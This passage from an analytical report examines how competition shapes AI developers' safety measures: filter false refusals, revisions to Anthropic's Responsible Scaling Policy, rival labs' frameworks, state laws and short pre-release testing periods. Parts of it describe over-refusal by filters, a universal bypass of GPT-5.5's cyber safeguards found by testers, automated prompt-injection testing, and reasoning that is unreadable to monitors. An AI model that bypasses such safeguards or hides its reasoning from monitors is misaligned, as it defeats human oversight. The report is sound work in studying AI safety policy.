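|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and had less than a fifth as many false refusals. Developers can therefore sometimes greatly reduce false refusals with little loss of caution.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with broader filters, which covered most of biology and chemistry, not just weapons. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of trusted organisations. When one of Fable 5's filters detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model (initially Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the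 figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for the weapons filter, but the new filters clearly caught far more harmless work.

In one announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Another, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), adds that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. To release the model sooner, the company added a crude layer and refined it later, rather than leaving the layer out. Neither announcement gives competition as the reason for the hurry.

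### Complaints and corrections

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models because of a reported weakness in Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic suspended access to both for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the filter it added to fix the weakness would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

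According to the personal blog rentierdigital.xyz, Fable 5's debugging score on a benchmark called BridgeBench fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the relaunch. The filters had diverted 9 of the 12 tasks to Opus 4.8, and the benchmark scored those as zero. The drop exaggerates the loss, since a real user would have received Opus 4.8's answer, but it shows how often the filters interrupted ordinary programming.

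Safeguards can also interfere with independent evaluation, which is itself a safeguard. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 at its launch because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days to help detect misuse.

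Anthropic responded by narrowing the filters. In August it rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the filter, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85%. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, than for Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* said that release addressed some, but not all, of the complaints about Fable. Fable 5.1, released in September, raised 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity, by Anthropic's count.

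A filter may intervene less often because it has become more accurate or because it has become more permissive. Anthropic made both kinds of change. It said that the new biology filter still caught harmful requests, but Fable 5.1 also let all users search source code for security flaws, which the company had previously restricted. Outsiders who see only the lower number of interventions can't tell how much protection was lost along with the false alarms.

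### Ability lost to filters and to training

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing them shows how much the filters reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's own results for version 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 long technical tasks, where Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its cybersecurity filters intervened, although paddo notes that the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, not cybersecurity.

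Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true drop could be noticeably larger or smaller than 5.1 points. Anthropic also ran the test with older, less precise filters, and the current ones may lower the score less. But the measured drop was larger than Fable's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5, so a drop of that size could change which of several closely matched models ranks first.

Safety training itself could also make a model less capable, because training a model to refuse changes the same parameters that store its other skills. This would be one form of what Dung and Mai call a safety tax. The comparison between Fable and Mythos can't show whether this happens, since both had the same training. A fair test would measure one model's ordinary work with and without the safety training. Developers are able to do this. Sharma and colleagues used versions of Claude that had no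 training to refuse harmful requests, but they compared how well the versions resisted misuse, not how well they reasoned or wrote code.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards can work without causing many unnecessary refusals. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 reliably gave harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. This rules out widespread overcaution, but not a loss of skill at difficult tasks. Anthropic also chose not to train Opus 5 on offensive hacking. SecurityWeek reported that the model found software flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at writing code to exploit them. If this pattern is typical, a developer can withhold a dangerous skill without losing much of a related useful one.

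Readable reasoning is another safeguard that may reduce performance. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second model can check those steps for signs of trouble. If a developer found that its model worked faster or better when it reasoned in a form people can't read, keeping the reasoning readable would mean giving up that improvement. Users might not notice a switch to unreadable reasoning, because the answers could look much the same.

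### Cheaper filters and the remaining costs

Developers have less reason to remove filters that use less computing. Few would risk a scandal, or a government order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, to save 1% of their computing. Removing the 2025 filters would have been more tempting, because they used nearly a fifth of it.

The harm from false refusals will not necessarily fall in the same way. As models become more capable, more subjects become dangerous enough to filter, and each one contains harmless work that the filter will sometimes block. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it widened the filter to most of biology because it thought its newer models could help an attacker more.

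A better filter can also replace another safeguard. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations, and said it hoped to release models with such abilities widely once its safeguards were strong enough. Two months later it released Fable 5 widely. The filters let Anthropic relax the limits on access, so the net gain in safety was smaller than their performance alone would suggest.

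Safeguards also take staff time, which more efficient computing does little to reduce. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the filter that Cunningham and colleagues built. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and the improved biology filter took several more weeks. A company can hire more testers to work at once, but it still has to fix what they find and test again. A developer racing to release a model may now gain far more by cutting a week of testing than by switching off a filter.

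## Company documents in which safety commitments depend on rivals

Frontier AI developers promise in their safety frameworks to carry out testing, and several also state when a competitor's behaviour would release them from a promise. These frameworks are unusually direct evidence of motive because some developers name competition themselves. Uber and Tesla gave technical reasons for removing safety layers, so outsiders had to infer any role competition played.

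### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of protections that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic would pause development and release if a model was about to need the next level's protections before they were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarised this commitment as a public promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

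Anthropic's safety commitment always had an exception for rivals. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that in 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, ordinary competition could trigger it. Anthropic could lower its own protections if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, though it said it would also press the US government to act.

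The company's log of changes records other revisions, some stricter and some looser:

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The third level of security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Theft by a few employees hardly affects the main dangers at that level |
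| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; new roadmaps and risk reports | One company can't control the risk from a whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that the company may still pause | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | A separate oversight body can demand outside review | None stated |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; at least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The threshold was hard to define, and some information is too sensitive to share widely |

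The May 2025 change shows how hard it is to judge a revision from its text. Anthropic first activated the third level of protections that same month, so it relaxed a requirement just as the company had to meet it. But the reason it gave didn't mention competitors and is plausible, because at that level the company was mainly worried about large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and a stolen copy would have much less effect on that risk.

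### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's promise to pause. The policy describes a collective action problem in which the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for, so it was reacting to a race it expected rather than to a particular rival's release.

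The policy now contains two lists. The first covers protections that Anthropic plans to provide whatever its rivals do. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, these include filters at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers. The second covers measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to keep foreign governments from stealing a model is now only on the second list.

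Competition was one of several reasons for the rewrite. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also complained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the top level of security as "currently not possible". A developer without rivals would also have struggled with ambiguous tests and impossible standards, so the rewrite doesn't show that competition alone ended the promise.

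Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring expensive new duties or a pause. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. The new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had already begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, which served part of the same purpose as the formal case.

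The rewrite removed a backstop, Anthropic's promise to stop if future protections came too late, but Williams and Freund found that it did not lower any protection already in place. A framework's text is poor evidence of which safety layers are in use, because a developer can loosen a filter without changing the text, or delete a promise and keep all its filters running. Only people who can inspect the systems, or compare their behaviour over time, could tell whether the layers themselves had changed.

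### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Anthropic replaced the promise mainly with ways for others to see what it is doing. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company calls these goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an in-house method that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October, before the deadline of 1 January 2027. It tested an automated system against the results of bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have failed to meet it, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

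The second replacement is a risk report every three to six months. Each report has to describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks, and disclose noteworthy changes in its protections since the last report. The risk reports are therefore a better place than the policy to look for a removed layer of protection, provided the company reports the change.

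The policy allows Anthropic to cite competition as a reason for accepting more danger. If a report concludes that the industry's systems pose a high risk, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic must explain how its protections compare with theirs. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the separate oversight body in the table above, must both approve the report, so the chief executive cannot make the decision alone.

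Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted version of the report.

Competition can weaken outside review even when a developer invites it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions may well have kept rivals from going faster, but they also prevented the public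 from checking METR's conclusions.

### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its rivals. Anthropic kept these commitments from an earlier version. The first two apply to a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. The last row of the table shows the situation that the appendix doesn't cover.

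| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
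| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better protection that would cost Anthropic no more | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close race with a careless competitor, or too little evidence to tell | None | No |

The commitment that applies when a developer has a clear lead resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leading team uses its lead to take more safety precautions. In both, a small lead leaves little room for precautions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The commitment may therefore seldom apply.

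The commitment to match careful rivals has a different weakness. It applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them. Suppose five competitors are close to the threshold and all five are careful, but each has only an 80% chance of being able to prove it. If these chances are independent, Anthropic would have evidence about all five only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. In the other 67% of cases, it would have no duty to match them, even though all five were careful.

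The rewrite also means that Anthropic no longer has to keep the stricter protections when nobody can tell what competitors are doing. Under the 2024 exception, it could lower its protections only if it had evidence of a careless rival. Now it has to raise them beyond its basic list only if there is evidence that its rivals are careful or that it is ahead of them.

Since version 3.1, the appendix has included a line that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even when no commitment applies. Anthropic described this line as a clarification, and it creates no new obligation.

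### Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe

Anthropic argues that pausing alone would hurt Anthropic and could leave everyone less safe. The race models mostly support the first claim. In the two-firm example, a firm does worst when it keeps its safety layer and its rival drops its own. The second claim needs a further assumption.

In the two-firm example, the firms' accident risks add up to 10 percentage points if both remove the layer and 6 if one firm keeps it. One firm's caution therefore helps bystanders even though it loses that firm money. Keeping the layer would make bystanders less safe only if it raised the rival's risk from 5% to more than 9%. In Gan's model, a single developer that slows down also reduces the chance of catastrophe, from 75% to 57%.

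Neither calculation includes a leading developer's influence on its rivals' safety, the benefit Anthropic is most worried about losing. If the developer's safety research makes rivals' models safer, or its example persuades them to add protections, its decline could increase the risk from their models. Anthropic has some evidence of such influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and some companies have since added filters against biological weapons. But they might have done so anyway, and a developer that slows down doesn't immediately lose its researchers or its influence.

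Someone who wants help making a weapon can choose the least protected model available, so once one capable model has no filter, filters on the others prevent less harm. This supports Anthropic's case for treating some protections as an industry-wide task. The argument doesn't apply in the same way to a model that sabotages its own developer's work, because a developer can reduce the danger from its own model whether or not its rivals do the same.

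Conditional promises can work in cases where unconditional ones fail. If both firms in the two-firm example could reliably promise to keep the layer as long as the other did, neither could gain by removing it first, and both would be better off keeping it. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals follows this logic. It would be more effective if other developers made the same promise and outsiders could verify their protections.

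### Broken promises and honest ones

Critics of the rewrite object that a promise restrains no one if the company drops it when it becomes expensive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The two-firm example supports the objection. Removing a layer earns a firm 22, so a promise to keep the layer changes the firm's decision only if breaking it would lose the firm more than 22. Anthropic's board could revise the policy in consultation with the Trust, and no outsider could enforce the old version, so the main penalty was damage to the company's reputation.

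A promise that people expect a company to drop also influences its competitors less, because the cautious response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict depends on the promise being credible. After February 2026, rivals had more reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep burdensome promises, including its new ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset, but said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the commitments were binding. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression.

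The old promise may have achieved something. Anthropic says it developed its input and output filters to comply with the policy, and those filters were expensive when it introduced them. The company might have built them anyway, and it has an interest in presenting its policy as effective. Still, the requirement for filters was specific, and Anthropic met it. The promises it abandoned concerned later levels of protection, which it had never fully defined.

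Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the promise, but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would put it behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception for rivals, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they preferred. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they thought less had been lost than some critics did.

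They still worried that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk would attract less attention than a pause, and that other companies could cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more. They also suggested that Anthropic could have made stronger promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. That suggestion is hard to answer with the collective action argument, because a staffing minimum would slow the company far less than a pause.

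### The threshold and the delay of late 2026

The new policy was first seriously tested within nine months. Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees, or expects to see, AI double the pace of progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. If computing and algorithms together would normally improve a model ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would improve it 81-fold (9 × 9). Since July 2026, an AI contribution that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not count.

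In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated from the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, when the threshold is 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July.

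On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A comparable admission could have meant a pause under the old policy, but now it mainly required monitoring, security research and publication. The announcement fits Williams and Freund's argument that companies are more candid when candour has milder consequences. Anthropic also had another reason to disclose it, because companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors.

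On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

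Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the six-week delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company might extend the six-week delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

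The delay is evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no competitor had announced it would wait too, and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise gives no sign that investors punished the company. A six-week delay is also a much smaller burden than the old promise, which would have required waiting until the protections were ready, however long that took.

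Management decided on the delay, and Anthropic did not add it to the policy. The company still listed the July version as current on 2 December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said he hoped to make such steps formal over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can shorten or drop them without publishing a revised policy.

Amodei argues that commercial competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. This is the same kind of incentive that rewarded better English hospitals, except that companies compete for job candidates instead of patients. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls it a "cool dynamic", but notes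 that candidates might praise a practice just to get a job at Anthropic. He also objects that a leading company draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best current practices inadequate.

Amodei doesn't rely on the race to the top alone. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but wrote that common limits on the speed of progress would require coordination. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some other large AI companies had joined Amodei's call for a slowdown.

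### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI added a more explicit clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels and requires safeguards for each. Under the clause, if another frontier developer releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that type of danger.

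The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The condition about overall risk is less strict than it sounds. If a dangerous model is already available without protection, a second may add little to overall risk, especially the risk from misuse. Several developers could each reach that conclusion in turn. The requirement to remain safer than the careless rival sets a minimum that depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attacks and the rival's stopped 40%, this condition alone would allow OpenAI to drop to 41%.

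The public announcement is the most useful condition for an outsider, because a quiet reduction would break the framework and any proper use of the clause would leave a dated record that competition was the reason. Few of the removals at Uber or Tesla left such a clear record.

In the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some protections do society much less good unless all relevant developers adopt them. It described these protections as recommendations for the industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later, in 2026.

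Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 depended on rivals less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce, but it counted a risk as critical only if the model would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophes. If a competitor had already released a model with the same ability, Meta's would no longer be unique, so that release could raise the level of capability at which Meta had to stop.

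xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on numerical targets. One was that its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests that the company had classed as forbidden. Such a target doesn't move when a rival behaves badly, although xAI can revise it.

| Developer and version | How rivals affect its commitments | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Duty to delay applies only with a clear lead or if all close rivals are careful | Board and Trust must approve if rivals' risks are a major part of the case for going ahead |
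| OpenAI, April 2025 | May lower requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm, announce, add no meaningful risk, stay safer than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of protections may depend on others adopting them | General statement without a set procedure |
| Meta, February 2025 | A rival's equally capable model can mean that Meta's is no longer a unique danger | Works through the definition of critical risk |
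| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical test targets don't depend on rivals | xAI sets and can revise the targets |

The clauses show that several developers foresaw competition as a reason to accept weaker protection and wanted the freedom to respond, but they can't show that any of these companies has switched off a filter or shortened its tests for that reason. The companies that wrote them may also be more candid than those whose frameworks have no such clauses, since a company can give in to competition without having mentioned it.

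### State laws on safety frameworks

Three US states have made publishing a framework a legal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It also forbids materially false statements about how a developer is carrying out its framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

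SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening its framework. A developer that makes a material change has to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, and it could lawfully cite a rival's behaviour as the justification. The law mainly makes it harder for a developer to secretly ignore a promise that is still in force.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, it requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, under 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm,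 but later amendments removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had stopped using a safeguard it still advertised, which nobody can learn from reading the framework. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company could pass by first lowering its standards.

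The laws may not cover the best-known safety commitments. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. A company with two such documents could weaken the voluntary one without changing the one the state enforces. Anthropic did publish and explain its February rewrite of the voluntary policy, but the policy already required it to publish any revision.

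Amodei's proposals for federal legislation would go further than the state laws. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, he wants legal limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the overall pace of frontier development. Because these limits would also apply to competitors, companies would have much less reason to make their safety commitments depend on what rivals do. He also thinks states should remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

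## What staff, outside testers and release records show about frontier models

Developers' staff, outside evaluators and the documents that accompany each model provide evidence of what developers do in practice, beyond what their safety frameworks promise. The evidence is clearest for testing before release, because testers and developers often state how long it took.

### OpenAI's testing time in 2025

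In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the work and said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be "more cautious, not less".

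The sources also objected to what OpenAI tested. Developers can test how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised material) and then measuring how dangerous it has become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised tests of this kind but had run them only on older, less capable models. Some tests also used a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before its development was complete, which a former employee called bad practice.

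OpenAI replied that automated testing had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning tests.

Published records support only part of the newspaper's account. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Miclchen collected them with an AI model and spot-checked the results. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 but did not state how long each one had access, so the "six months" may be the length of the whole programme rather than of any one tester's access. OpenAI said that an outside evaluation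 of o3, the model it was about to launch when the article appeared, lasted 15 days, while METR said three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days. At least one outside group therefore had much longer to test the model than the newspaper's sources described, though others may have had less.

The article is more direct about motive than the published records on Uber or Tesla. Its sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But they were anonymous and self-selected, like many press sources on Uber, and no public memo or schedule confirms their account.

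### Outside testers' time since 2024

The table gives some of the periods that miclchen found. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
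| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
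| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks over the period in which the Financial Times reported a cut in testing time. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, had the shortest testing period in the table. Comparisons between testers are rough because a biology test and a test of hacking ability take different amounts of work, and developers often don't disclose how long testers had.

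It is easier to establish that testing periods are short than that they are shrinking. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 working days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long.

Lack of time can leave a planned check without a result. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without waiting for one, and disclosed this in the system card.

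A short testing period can greatly reduce the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a team needs ten working days on average to find a particular flaw, and its chance of finding it on any given day stays constant. The chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is 26% for three days, 78% for 15 and 86% for 20. Five teams working independently for three days would together have the same 78% chance as one team working for 15. Automated testing can also save time by running many attacks at once, which supports OpenAI's reply. It helps less with Apollo's problem, because someone has to design a new experiment before anyone can run it.

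OpenAI has since published evidence that automation can do part of the work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI used to train and test its models against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. With Astra, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. In a separate set of tests, half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the results more convincing.

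A developer's automated tests may miss the same weaknesses as its other internal checks, which would be a common-cause failure. OpenAI itself has described outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Their method worked for every kind of malicious request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final version, so only OpenAI checked the repair of a serious fault that independent testers had found.

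### Release records from several developers

Release dates and system cards (Google and xAI call theirs model cards) are easier to check than staff accounts. OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki *Lab Behavior & Industry*.

| Model | Release | What the developer or testers did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | Google published the model card about three weeks later and called the first release experimental |
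| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | OpenAI published no system card and said this was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | xAI published the model card about six weeks later |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Anthropic limited access to selected organisations |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | OpenAI released the model before the UK institute could verify the final safeguards |
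| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI slowed development to add safeguards and published the system card on release day |

When a company publishes a model card weeks after the model, customers and researchers use the model during that time without being able to examine the test results. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late, because the company may have finished testing before it finished writing. A missing card is even harder to interpret, because a developer can decide for itself which models count as frontier models.

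Publishing on time doesn't guarantee a complete account either. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. These corrections are useful, and a dated change log lets outsiders see them, but anyone who relied on the card in the first six days had a less cautious version.

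Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month and, according to Transformer, were similarly capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on the model to refuse dangerous requests from unvetted users. The companies were competing with each other, so competition alone did not determine which safety layer each one used. Anthropic released Fable 5 widely two months later, with filters. It may have done so because OpenAI had a similar model on sale or because the filters were ready, and the dates fit both explanations.

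Restricted access has also become more common. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that reserve each company's most capable cybersecurity models for vetted users. Withholding a model from other customers sacrifices sales, so these programmes are evidence against the view that competition always leads developers to release whatever they can. However, the vetted users may pay too, and a restricted release lets a company advertise an ability before the company can safely sell it to everyone.

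### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack

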